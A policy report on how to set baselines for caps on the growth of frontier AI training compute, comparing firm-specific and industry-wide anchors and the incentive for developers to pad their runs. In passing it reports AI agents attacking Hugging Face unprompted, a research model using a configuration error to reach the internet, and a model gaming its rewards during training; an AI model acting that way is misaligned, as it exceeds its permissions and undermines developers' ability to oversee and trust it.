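# Firm-specific and industry-wide baselines for caps on frontier AI compute growth

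## What a growth cap limits and what it is measured from

A growth cap on AI compute limits how much a developer may increase the computation it uses to train its models from one year to the next. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its output. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). Recent rules and proposals set thresholds at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

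A growth cap such as "at most double each year" needs a starting amount, called the baseline. The baseline determines how large a developer's next model may be and whether the developer benefits from raising its compute use before the rule begins. No government appears to have such a cap in force, and hardly anyone has written about baselines for one. This report therefore relies on the arithmetic of the rules and on older schemes that faced the same choice, above all the European Union's market in emission allowances.

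A cap targets the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given time. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) argued for identifying the frontier by compute, because the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) notes, drawing on earlier work, that a regulator can quantify compute early in a model's development and that outsiders can verify the figure. The essay *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety* points out that frontier training also depends on large amounts of hardware from a very specific supply chain, which gives anyone who wants to restrain AI some leverage.

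It makes sense to state the limit as a multiple. Each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, so a fixed yearly increment would yield less progress every year, while a fixed multiple allows a steadier pace. Compute is still an imperfect proxy for capability, because improved methods produce a better model from the same number of operations a year later. As an example with invented rates, if the cap lets run sizes double each year and better methods double what each operation achieves, effective compute grows fourfold a year. The cap limits only the growth in run size.

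### Ceilings, budgets and thresholds

A cap can be a per-run ceiling, which limits the size of any single training run, or a compute budget, which limits the total compute that a company or a whole industry uses over a period. Suppose a developer has enough chips for 30 units of compute in a year and faces a limit of 20. Under a per-run ceiling, it can train one model with 20 units and use the other 10 for a second model or hundreds of small experiments. Under a compute budget, it can still put all 20 units into a single run, but it must leave the other 10 unused or use them for something the budget doesn't cover.

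A ceiling suits someone who fears what a much larger model might be able to do. It does little about AI systems that do research on their own successors, because that research can consist of many small runs. A budget covers those runs, but it invites disputes over which compute counts toward it. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes limits under which companies would spend less compute on making AI better and more on safety and on inference, the running of finished models. But a model that writes training data for its successor is also performing inference, and only the purpose distinguishes this from other inference.

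A growth cap also differs from the fixed thresholds already common in AI policy. A fixed threshold stays the same until someone amends it, and crossing it normally brings duties rather than a ban. The framework published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses fixed thresholds. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Their duties would include a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic wants the criteria reviewed at least once a year, while Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators revisit thresholds quarterly or half-yearly.

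A growth cap does the revising by formula:

permitted quantity next year = g × baseline

The growth factor, g, is the yearly multiplier. With g = 2, the limit can rise each year without a change to the law, but also without anyone having to ask whether last year's models were safe enough to justify the increase. By contrast, under Transformer's scheme for fixed thresholds, models above the threshold would be tested for dangerous capabilities, and the threshold would rise only if the tests found none.

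### The pacing debate in December 2026

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly supported limits on the speed of AI development. The limits they propose are measured in time and capability, so they need no baseline in FLOP.

"Pacing" means a deliberate slowdown short of a halt. In July 2026 an open letter asked Washington to back international work on the methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies when the blogger thezvi printed its text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter sets no limit; the signatories wanted the means to slow down later. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, also by thezvi, quotes Dean Ball, who signed the letter, describing the slowdown he had in mind as temporary and as leading to a rate of progress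 still much faster than today's. Someone with that view could accept a generous growth factor, since he wants to prevent a future acceleration.

Companies ask for a common rule because holding back alone puts them at a disadvantage. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes how every week of delay gives rivals the chance to release a better model and to win customers, investors and researchers with it.

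Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), took up the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He argued that an extra year or two would let safety research catch up. A growth cap would belong in his plan for coordination among democratic countries, which calls for common safety standards and for "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He does not specify a unit or a starting figure for those limits.

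His sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is more concrete. In it he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable and proposes five principles for legislation. Three concern risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with access like an employee's. The other two concern speed and are described in La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days to keep a model from moving on to its own successor without human involvement. A regulator could also block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds if their safeguards fell short. The waiting period limits how quickly generations follow one another but not their size. The thresholds depend on what a model can do, regardless of how much compute went into it.

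Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage, by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the delay. A per-run ceiling has the same weakness, since research below the ceiling can offset part of its effect. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants development to stop altogether and considers the company's own 14-day trial waiting period far too short.

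OpenAI's proposals also concern capability. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and other measurements. Developers would not cross the limits until researchers reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he named neither an initial limit nor a date. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed him and linked the idea to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September. According to UA.News's summary, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on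 30 November on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

A common limit on perplexity would hold every developer to the same level, regardless of its past compute. It would still restrain compute indirectly, because more training compute generally improves prediction. Better methods generally do too, so a perplexity limit would also restrain their use, while a limit in FLOP would not.

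Outside analysts discuss compute more directly. Leicht, of the think tank Carnegie, divides pacing into three types of measures, which he wants applied in sequence: input limits, safety gates that a developer must clear before going further, and speed limits on progress itself. He writes that input limits are easy to measure and agree to, but also fairly easy to game. His definition is based on how much goes into AI development as opposed to other uses, and it sets no starting year or quantity to measure from. ChinaTalk lists his work alongside that of Forethought's Avi Parrack and the AI Futures Project. It treats restrictions on companies' inputs or methods, such as limits on compute, as the most representative form of pacing so far.

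The Institute for Progress, another think tank, would steer resources instead of capping them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and then give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. One of their tests for any policy is that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious developers. A cap set as a multiple of a developer's own past runs does poorly on that test, because a developer that held back would get a lower cap.

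### What counts towards the largest training run

The simplest basis for a baseline is a developer's largest training run, meaning the most compute it has used to train one model under a stated counting rule. The choice of rule matters a good deal. In its 2024 *Issue Brief*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a narrow view of what to count. Casper and colleagues take a wide view and argue that the Forum's exclusions would let developers hide substantial parts of their work.

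Developers train several versions of a model, test them and drop most. The Forum leaves out these discarded branches, reasoning that the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Casper and colleagues count them because the developer arrived at the final model by trying and dropping versions. Developers also often discard intermediate results to save memory, then calculate them again. The Forum excludes this recomputation because it adds nothing to the model's capability, whereas Casper and colleagues would count all the compute that a developer uses on the project.

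Distillation, in which a developer trains a strong "teacher" model and uses its output to train another, can involve larger sums. Casper and colleagues' example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developers reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of the teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Synthetic data, which one model produces for another to learn from, raises the same difficulty. Producing it takes a lot of computation but little money, while data from human writers costs money but takes no computation. Casper and colleagues therefore want separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that a developer cannot stay below one by substituting money for computation or the reverse.

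Developers often make many variants of one base model through post-training, the further training that turns a raw pretrained model into a usable product. The Forum would have them report only the best variant in a fixed period, such as six months, and "best" can be based on the developer's own overall evaluation. This is sensible for a duty to run safety tests but awkward for a baseline, because the best variant may not be the one with the most compute, and the developer would be choosing its own starting figure.

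Even from the wide count, Casper and colleagues exclude the compute behind open models and datasets that a developer obtains free from others, though a regulator might still count the compute behind models and datasets that the developer itself released in, say, the previous six months. They also let developers exclude work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if an auditable report justifies the exclusion.

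All of this advice assumes a fixed threshold, under which a developer gains from a low compute count. A growth cap reverses that incentive while the regulator measures the baseline, because the formula multiplies the baseline count. Once the cap applies, the developer gains from a low count again. Neither the Forum nor Casper and colleagues discuss this reversal, but it follows from the formula. It lets a developer benefit from every optional exemption in both periods, for example by including its safety work in the baseline year and excluding it in every later year.

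A developer could exploit the choice of measuring method in the same way. The Forum accepts either a formula based on the model's architecture and training settings or a hardware method that multiplies chip-days by the chip's peak speed. Chips seldom run at their peak, so the hardware method usually gives a higher total. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for 100 days. The hardware method gives about 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the chips did useful training work at 40 per cent of their peak, the formula gives about 3.5 × 10²⁶. A developer that used the hardware method for its baseline and the formula for its next run could increase its actual compute by a factor of 2.5 before using any permitted growth. The Forum also allows approximations that change the total by less than 5 per cent, which have a smaller effect. If the baseline were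 measured 5 per cent too high and the next run 5 per cent too low, a nominal doubling would allow growth by a factor of 2 × 1.05 / 0.95, or about 2.2.

A regulator can close these gaps by locking the method, so that the same rule governs the baseline and every later run, and a developer claims an exemption in both or in neither. Locking does not stop a developer from actually using extra compute to raise its baseline. Baseline inflation means using or reporting more compute than is otherwise worthwhile in order to raise a future cap. The wide count lets a developer do this by running pointless branches and discarding them, but excluding discarded branches would let it move real work into branches that the cap does not cover.

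### Four anchors and an invented industry

How much a developer gains by inflating a baseline depends on where the baseline comes from. A firm-specific cap is the developer's own largest run multiplied by the growth factor. A shared cap sets one limit on run size for all developers, based on an industry figure such as the largest or average run. Under output-based benchmarking, a developer receives free allowances equal to its output times a standard amount of compute per unit of output. An auction needs no baseline for each developer, because the regulator fixes a total and developers bid for parts of it.

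Baseline weight gives a way to compare them. It is how far the baseline behind a developer's cap rises when its own measured run rises by one unit. Write R for the developer's measured run and B for the baseline behind its cap, and hold everyone else's runs fixed:

w = change in B / change in R

One extra unit of compute in the measuring year then raises the later cap by g × w units, which is g units at a weight of 1 and none at a weight of 0. This measure is arithmetic for comparing rules, not an established term, and it captures only the incentive to inflate the baseline. Two rules with the same weight can still leave a newcomer with very different room to grow, and charges of entrenchment concern that difference.

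This comparison uses an invented industry with four developers. Developer A's largest training run used 10 units of compute, B's used 4 and C's used 1. D is an entrant that has money and staff but has not yet trained a model. The growth factor is 2. Only the proportions matter, so a unit can be any amount of compute.

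## Caps based on each developer's own largest training run

Under a firm-specific cap, the regulator records each developer's largest training run up to some date and lets the limit grow from there:

cap in year t = gᵗ × B

B is the developer's own baseline, and year 0 is the year in which the regulator measures it. In the invented industry, with g = 2, the caps are:

| | Baseline | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
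|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Developer B | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Developer C | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Developer D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling a largest run of zero gives a cap of zero, so an entrant like D needs a separate rule. The other three developers' caps keep the measuring year's ratio of 10 to 4 to 1. Even if C raises more money than A and hires better researchers, its cap remains a tenth of A's, and the gap between their caps widens from 9 units to 72 by year 3. If A cannot pay for an 80-unit run that year, the developers' actual runs will be closer in size than their caps.

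The rule disrupts existing plans less than any cap that ignores developers' past runs. Every established developer can repeat its largest run on the first day and then grow, so none has to abandon a model that is a normal step up from its last one. A common limit of 8 units would stop A from repeating a run it has already done, while a common limit of 20 would not restrain C for years. The Substack writer felipecalerof raises this second problem in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, arguing that company-level caps would bind only the leaders and let more followers catch up with them, which is worse for some types of risk. A firm-specific cap restrains any developer that wants to grow faster than g, whatever the size of its largest run.

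It also permits less compute across the four developers' largest runs. In year 1 their limits add up to 30 units, compared with 80 if all four could train at A's limit of 20. These totals don't cover the developers' other compute use. felipecalerof puts the final training run at about 10 per cent of a company's research and development compute, based on one estimate for one company in one year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* likewise finds that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A compute budget would need total use as its baseline.

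The formula leaves open how to define the baseline. It can be the developer's largest training run or an average over several runs or years. It can stay fixed or roll forward, so that each year's cap depends on the year before. A rolling baseline can grow from the amount of compute the developer was allowed to use or from the amount it actually used. Growth from the permitted amount gives the same caps as a fixed baseline, because a limit that starts at 20 and doubles each year rises to 40 and then 80 whatever the developer trains. Growth from actual use gives developers different incentives.

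### What a padded baseline is worth

If the baseline is fixed at the developer's peak, a developer that learns in year 0 that the cap is coming can raise its future caps by enlarging its largest run. Because the baseline weight is 1, each extra FLOP raises the cap by g FLOP in year 1, g² FLOP in year 2, and so on.

What this is worth depends on how tightly the cap binds. Write λₜ for the value to the developer of one more permitted FLOP in year t, after it has paid for the computation itself. If the developer would not fill its cap anyway, λₜ is zero. Write β for the discount factor, the present value of one dollar a year from now. Over T years the gain from one FLOP of padding is

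W = βgλ₁ + β²g²λ₂ + … + βᵀgᵀλ_T

This follows from the cap formula; the figures that go into it here are invented. Let g be 2, β be 0.9 and the period five years, and let one FLOP cost c. Permission for an extra FLOP is worth 0.3c in the first year and half as much in each later year:

λₜ = 0.3c × 0.5ᵗ⁻¹

The halving accounts for cheaper chips and for the lower value of each extra FLOP as runs get larger. It exactly offsets the doubling of the cap, so every year contributes 0.6c before discounting. After discounting, the five years contribute 0.54c, 0.49c, 0.44c, 0.39c and 0.35c, which makes W about 2.2c. A FLOP that does not improve the model therefore costs c but gives the developer later permission worth about 2.2c, and the developer recovers the cost by the end of the second year.

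Padding will often have a net cost below c. Without a cap, a developer would choose a run size at which the last FLOP is worth roughly what it costs. The first extra training beyond that size is nearly free, so even a small W makes it worth doing. As the run grows, each additional FLOP improves the model less. Permission also becomes less valuable, because a larger baseline loosens the later caps. The 2.2c figure therefore applies to the first bit of padding and overstates the gain from making a run ten times as large.

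A separate dummy run is much less worthwhile than training a real model for too long, because the dummy run has to match the existing record before it raises the baseline at all. If A's record is 10 units and each unit of FLOP costs c, a dummy run of 12 units costs 12c but adds only 2 units to the baseline, which are worth 4.4c. The dummy run breaks even at a little over 18 units, and only if λₜ stays the same despite such a large increase. A regulator should therefore expect overtrained models more than dummy runs, and overtraining is harder to detect.

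The result is sensitive to the value of permission. If λ₁ were 0.14c instead of 0.3c and halved in the same way, useless padding would only just break even. Doubt about whether the cap will come into force also weakens the incentive to pad. With the original figures, a useless FLOP pays off only if the developer thinks the cap is at least 45 per cent likely. If the FLOP recovers half its cost by improving the model, 23 per cent is enough. A higher growth factor strengthens the incentive by multiplying every FLOP in the baseline, but weakens it by loosening the caps, which lowers λₜ.

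Developers could do this without buying chips. If the final run takes only a tenth of research compute, a developer can make it several times larger by moving chips from experiments. The developer would lose those experiments, which may well be worth more than the chip time.

### When the newest model isn't the largest

A baseline set by a developer's largest training run may not closely reflect the compute it uses to train its current models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, though the exact numbers are uncertain.

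Most language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until researchers found methods for "reasoning models" that made additional post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. OpenAI applied them to a smaller model because doing so at the scale of GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, data and experiments than it could manage under pressure from competitors. Epoch estimates, based on press reports of OpenAI's projections, that the company's total spending on research compute still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

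Suppose, with invented figures, that the older model took 10 units of compute and the newer one took 4, and that the rule is meant to let compute double in the first year. A baseline set at the peak of 10 gives a first-year cap of 20 units, which is five times the newer model's compute. A baseline set at the newer model's 4 gives a cap of 8, so the developer could not repeat its older run. A baseline set at the average of the two gives a cap of 14.

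One advantage of using a developer's largest run as the baseline is that the developer keeps its full allowance if it finds a way to train with less compute. It would lose some of that allowance if the baseline were its newest run. But the unused allowance can lead to a sudden jump if the developer later applies the new method at the old scale or beyond. Epoch AI expected something like this when it wrote that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than either predecessor.

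Basing a cap on a developer's largest training run also rewards large runs that did not produce a leading model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Epoch AI cites Llama 4 Behemoth as a model that exceeded three times GPT-4's compute without clearly outperforming competitors' best models. Its developer, Meta, could therefore start from a higher baseline than a rival that had built a better model with less compute.

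### Rolling baselines and the pauses of 2026

If the baseline rolls forward on actual use, the rule becomes

cap in year t = g × largest run in year t − 1

Each FLOP the developer leaves unused this year now lowers next year's cap by g FLOP, and the loss carries forward through every later year in which the developer would have filled its cap. The developer has an incentive to pad its largest run every year except the last, although it can pad only up to the current cap.

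Suppose A may use 40 units in year 2 but needs only 25 for the model it wants to build. With a fixed baseline, it trains with 25 and its cap for year 3 is 80. With a rolling baseline, training with 25 would make its cap for year 3 only 50. If A expects to want more than 50, and W is still above the cost of a FLOP, it does better to use the other 15 units too. Every developer in this position trains up to its limit, so the cap drives compute growth as well as limiting it.

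A pause is the extreme case of leaving permission unused. Suppose A trains at its cap of 20 units in year 1 and then spends year 2 on safety work, with no run larger than 5 units. Its cap in year 3 depends heavily on the variant:

| Baseline | A's cap in year 3 |
|---|---|
| Fixed, or rolling on the permitted level | 80 |
| Rolling on the largest run so far | 40 |
| Rolling on the previous year's largest run | 10 |

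If A had trained nothing at all in year 2, the last variant would give it a cap of zero in every later year.

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026, when no compute cap was in place. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to deploy. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer and restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

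Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, stood idle for several weeks during the summer. The company also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic will wait longer if it finds its safeguards insufficient in January.

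A pause of 11 or 14 days in the middle of a year may have no effect on a rolling baseline, since the developer can still finish its largest run by December. Anthropic's delay runs over New Year, so its effect depends on how the regulator dates runs. If a run counts in the year it finishes, a large pretraining run that starts in November would probably have counted for 2027 anyway. If it counts in the year it starts, the delay moves it from 2026 to 2027. Suppose the delayed run takes 20 units and the largest other run of 2026 took 10. The caps for 2027 and 2028 would then be 20 and 40, instead of 40 and 80 on the original schedule. The six-week delay would halve the developer's caps, which is equivalent to losing a full year of growth.

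The regulator could soften this by letting the limit rise continuously with the time since the developer's last record run. If the limit doubled every year, a developer would lose at most about 8 per cent of its allowed compute from a six-week delay, and less than 3 per cent from a two-week delay. It would lose nothing if it used the extra allowance in the delayed run, though that again encourages it to train a larger model than planned.

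The pauses show that holding back already had serious drawbacks, though not what either company would have done under a cap. OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic warned investors in the filing for its stock market listing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Under a rolling baseline, a developer that held back would also be allowed less compute later.

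A regulator that exempted safety pauses would have to establish what the developer would otherwise have trained. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. An exemption would also give every developer a reason to announce ambitious plans and then postpone them. If the cap instead grows from the developer's previous permitted level, no exemption is needed, because a developer that pauses for any reason loses no permitted compute.

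The drawback is that unused permission accumulates, so after its year off, A could go from a 20-unit record to 80 units in one step. felipecalerof describes a related "overhang" effect, in which chips and methods keep improving during a restriction and progress can resume faster than before once the restriction ends. A regulator worried about sudden jumps could add a second limit, such as barring any run larger than four times the developer's last record. That would restore some of the incentive to keep the record high, but only for developers that expect to reach the second limit.

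Fixed baselines also let a leader calculate how long it can stop increasing its training compute before a rival overtakes it. If A stops at 10 units, Developer B may train with 8 units in year 1 and passes A only in year 2. A therefore has more than a year before B can train a larger model. A could still fall behind in capability much sooner, because a change in methods like the one behind GPT-5, which cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold, would far outweigh A's two-and-a-half-fold lead in compute.

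The counting rule also affects how cautiously developers train. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. The wide count that Casper and colleagues favour would include those three days in the run, while the Frontier Model Forum's narrow count would exclude them. Under the wide count, discarded training from before the baseline date would raise the developer's later cap. Once the cap applied, discarded training would count against it, so a developer close to its limit would have reason to keep a flawed stretch of training.

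### Baseline dates, averages, outliers and audits

The most effective remedy for padding is to measure a period that ended before anyone expected the rule. No developer can then alter its baseline, and W no longer affects any decision it still has to make. A suitable end date is hard to find. The employees' letter of July 2026 made a slowdown a public topic, and in September Amodei called for limits on the rate of progress. Neither proposed a cap on run sizes, but a developer that took them as a sign that one was coming could have padded its runs from then on. A measuring period that covered all of 2026 would also penalize companies that paused during the year. Anthropic's delayed model would fall outside the period, while a rival that started a similar run in November might have the whole run counted in its baseline.

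An earlier baseline date avoids both problems, but the baseline soon becomes outdated. If a developer's largest run grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch gave in 2025 for the most compute-intensive models, a baseline from one year ago is a fifth of its present run. A cap of twice that baseline would be two-fifths of the present run, so the developer would have to shrink its runs, and the rule would lose its main practical advantage. The regulator can update the old baselines by multiplying them all by the same factor. This creates no incentive to pad, because the factor does not depend on what any one developer has done since the baseline date. But a developer that has grown faster than the rest may still have a cap too low for its current models, while one that has not grown gets spare room.

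The early date discourages padding only if developers believe the regulator will keep it. If they see an even chance that the regulator will later replace the old figures with current ones, a FLOP of padding today raises their expected baseline by half as much as it would if the replacement were certain. Any grandfathering scheme faces this problem as its base years grow old.

Averaging the baseline over several years weakens the incentive to pad, but it also lowers the caps of growing developers. A three-year average cuts the weight of any one year's run to a third, which lowers W in the example from 2.2c to about 0.74c. Useless padding then no longer pays, although padding that recovers more than about 26 per cent of its cost still does. If A's largest runs in three successive years took 2.5, 5 and 10 units, the average is 5.8 and the first cap is below 12 instead of 20. The regulator could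 correct for this by scaling A's average up to its latest run, using the growth observed before the rule, but the scaling also multiplies the padding and raises W to about 1.3c. With fivefold yearly growth the same correction brings W to about 1.8c, so averaging does little to discourage padding by developers that grow this fast unless the regulator accepts much lower caps for them.

Excluding outliers, meaning runs far larger than a developer's others, would rule out a crude dummy run. It would also rule out legitimate runs, because frontier models have grown in large steps. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's usual increase between whole-numbered GPT generations at around a hundredfold. If the test is fixed, such as a maximum of three times the previous record, developers know how far they can pad a run without having it excluded. The regulator could instead use the second-largest run as the baseline.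 Lengthening the largest run would then not raise the baseline, but lengthening the second-largest would, until the two were equal. If A's top two runs took 10 and 6 units, it could add up to 4 units to its baseline.

An audit can detect compute that a developer reports but never used. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to log all their workloads in GPU-hours, the hours each chip runs, and to record what each workload was for. They concede that their basic method would not be robust enough under the adversarial pressure that a slowdown would create, but argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent. That figure is for verifying how a company divides its compute between activities, so it may not apply to the size of a single run. Even a perfect log would record a padded run as real training, because the chips did the work.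 An auditor would have to judge whether the last weeks of training were worthwhile, which would be hard because companies often run experiments that turn out to be useless.

Developers would have less incentive to pad if padding were more expensive. felipecalerof proposes a progressive tax on research compute below a hard cap, though for reasons unrelated to baselines. In the example, a charge of more than 1.2c on each extra FLOP during the measuring period would make useless padding unprofitable. It would also more than double the marginal cost of useful training, which is a lot to ask of an industry before the cap has begun.

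A cap set as a share of a company's compute does not need a past training run as its baseline. Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest limiting research that makes AI more capable to 15 per cent of a company's compute. Inflating a training run or pausing training this year would not change next year's percentage. The permitted amount would still grow with every chip the company bought, so a developer with the money to double its data centres could also double its capabilities research.

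## Caps based on the industry's largest or average run

For a shared cap, the regulator can write a path into the rule in advance, with a starting figure and a growth factor. It can let the limit follow the largest run that any developer has completed to date. Or it can multiply the average run of all developers, or of the top few, by the growth factor. In the invented industry, where the four developers' largest runs took 10, 4, 1 and 0 units, a growth factor of 2 gives each of them these limits:

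| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 3, all four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed path starting from 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 320 |
| Largest run to date, if A always trains up to the limit | 20 | 40 | 80 | 320 |
| Largest run to date, if A stops at 10 and B doubles each year | 20 | 20 | 32 | 128 |
| Average of A, B and C, measured once | 10 | 20 | 40 | 160 |

Firm-specific caps would permit 120 units in year 3, 80 of them for A. The fixed path would permit 320, which is more than the industry would train, because C may not be able to fund an 80-unit run and D may never train anything.

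### The 0.2 OOMs/year target

An early proposal for a fixed path came from Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a tenfold increase, so 0.2 OOMs a year means growth of 58 per cent, or a doubling every 18 months. The path starts at 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022:

limit in year y = 10²⁴ × 1.58ʸ⁻²⁰²² FLOP

Nardo offered this as a common target, like the 2°C goal in climate policy, and left open how anyone would enforce it.

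Nardo chose a starting date already in the past, reasoning that if the path began on the day of the agreement, anyone who wanted a looser limit would gain by delaying the negotiations. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the path started from the record on the day of signing, a year's delay at that rate would raise the starting point fivefold, while a path already under way would have risen only 1.58-fold. Every later limit would be about 3.2 times as large.

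Backdating avoids this but can put the limit far below existing models. Nardo's path allows 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 and reaches 10²⁵ only in 2027. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had already identified 33 models that it estimated were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 80 times the 2026 limit. The path would not permit a run of that size until the mid-2030s.

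Nardo calculated that GPT-4 would have had to wait until March 2029. One reader objected in the comments that every developer without its own GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until then, which made adoption much less likely. If the owner of an oversized model may keep using it, a backdated path protects that owner from competition for years, even though the same limit formally applies to everyone.

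### Growth slower than hardware progress

Another reader of *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* argued that the limit should rise slightly faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Under a slower limit, the reader said, an overhang of computing capacity builds up, and someone who breaks the rule can then leap well past the best legal models. Someone replied in the comments that the proposed limit, which doubles every 18 months, already rises faster than Moore's law.

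That reply still holds, narrowly, if we consider chip performance per dollar, which has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. With the limit rising by 58 per cent a year, the chip cost of a run at the limit would rise by about 6 per cent a year, so such runs would not become affordable to many more people.

The total supply of chips, however, is growing faster than the limit would. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If both rates continued for five years, a quarter's new chips could carry out about ten times as many limit-sized runs as they can today. Developers would use the chips for experiments and for serving customers, but the chips' owners could redirect them to a forbidden run. Many of those owners are outside the small group a regulator would watch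 most closely, since Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers.

The overhang also makes enforcement harder. felipecalerof points out that as it grows, more actors can reach the ceiling and each has more to gain by breaking it. He adds that a restriction lasting several years might slow hardware progress, because weaker demand would reduce the large-scale production that partly drives chipmakers' improvements. He isn't confident about that, and a limit on individual runs would not reduce demand for inference. One participant in the 2023 discussion accepted the overhang as the lesser problem, since stopping defectors might be easier than making AI safe on a very short schedule.

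Better methods also raise what a developer can do within the limit. Nardo's suggested measure, the "effective training footprint", is meant to correct for this. It adds the compute of any earlier model that a new one builds on, and if a major innovation cuts the compute needed for a given score by some factor, it multiplies the new model's count by that factor. Existing estimates of progress in methods range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). If the regulator counted all of that progress, then under a 58 per cent limit on the footprint, the actual compute used in the largest runs would have to shrink by between 12 and 70 per cent every year.

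### Baseline weights under shared rules

Once a fixed path has its starting figure, no developer can change the limit by training more. Every developer's baseline weight is zero, so none gains from padding its runs. Before the figure is set, however, if developers expect the legislature to start from the current record, the leader has the same reason to inflate its runs as it would under a firm-specific cap. That incentive returns whenever developers expect a revision.

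The largest-run rule gives the leader a weight of one and everyone else a weight of zero, while an average over N developers gives each a weight of 1/N. If the regulator measures the baseline once and lets all later limits grow from it, the value of padding is the value under firm-specific caps multiplied by the developer's weight. With the invented prices used for firm-specific caps, a useless FLOP that cost c brought its developer later permission worth about 2.2c. Averaging over five developers cuts that to 0.44c, so useless padding loses money, but training that recovers more than 56 per cent of its cost by improving the model is still worth adding. Averaging over only the top two cuts it to 1.1c, so even a useless FLOP is profitable.

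The other 1.76c goes to the other four developers, whose limits rise by the same amount. If all five add one FLOP each, the average rises by a full FLOP, and each developer spends c to gain 2.2c. But each would gain more by leaving the extra training to the other four, since it would then get 1.76c at no cost instead of a net 1.2c. So inflation under an average depends on cooperation. Five companies that meet regularly to discuss common safety standards might manage it, perhaps without an explicit agreement, by all training for longer than they need to. The 2.2c is probably too high for this case, though, because permission is valuable partly for letting a company outgrow its rivals, and that advantage disappears when all the limits rise together.

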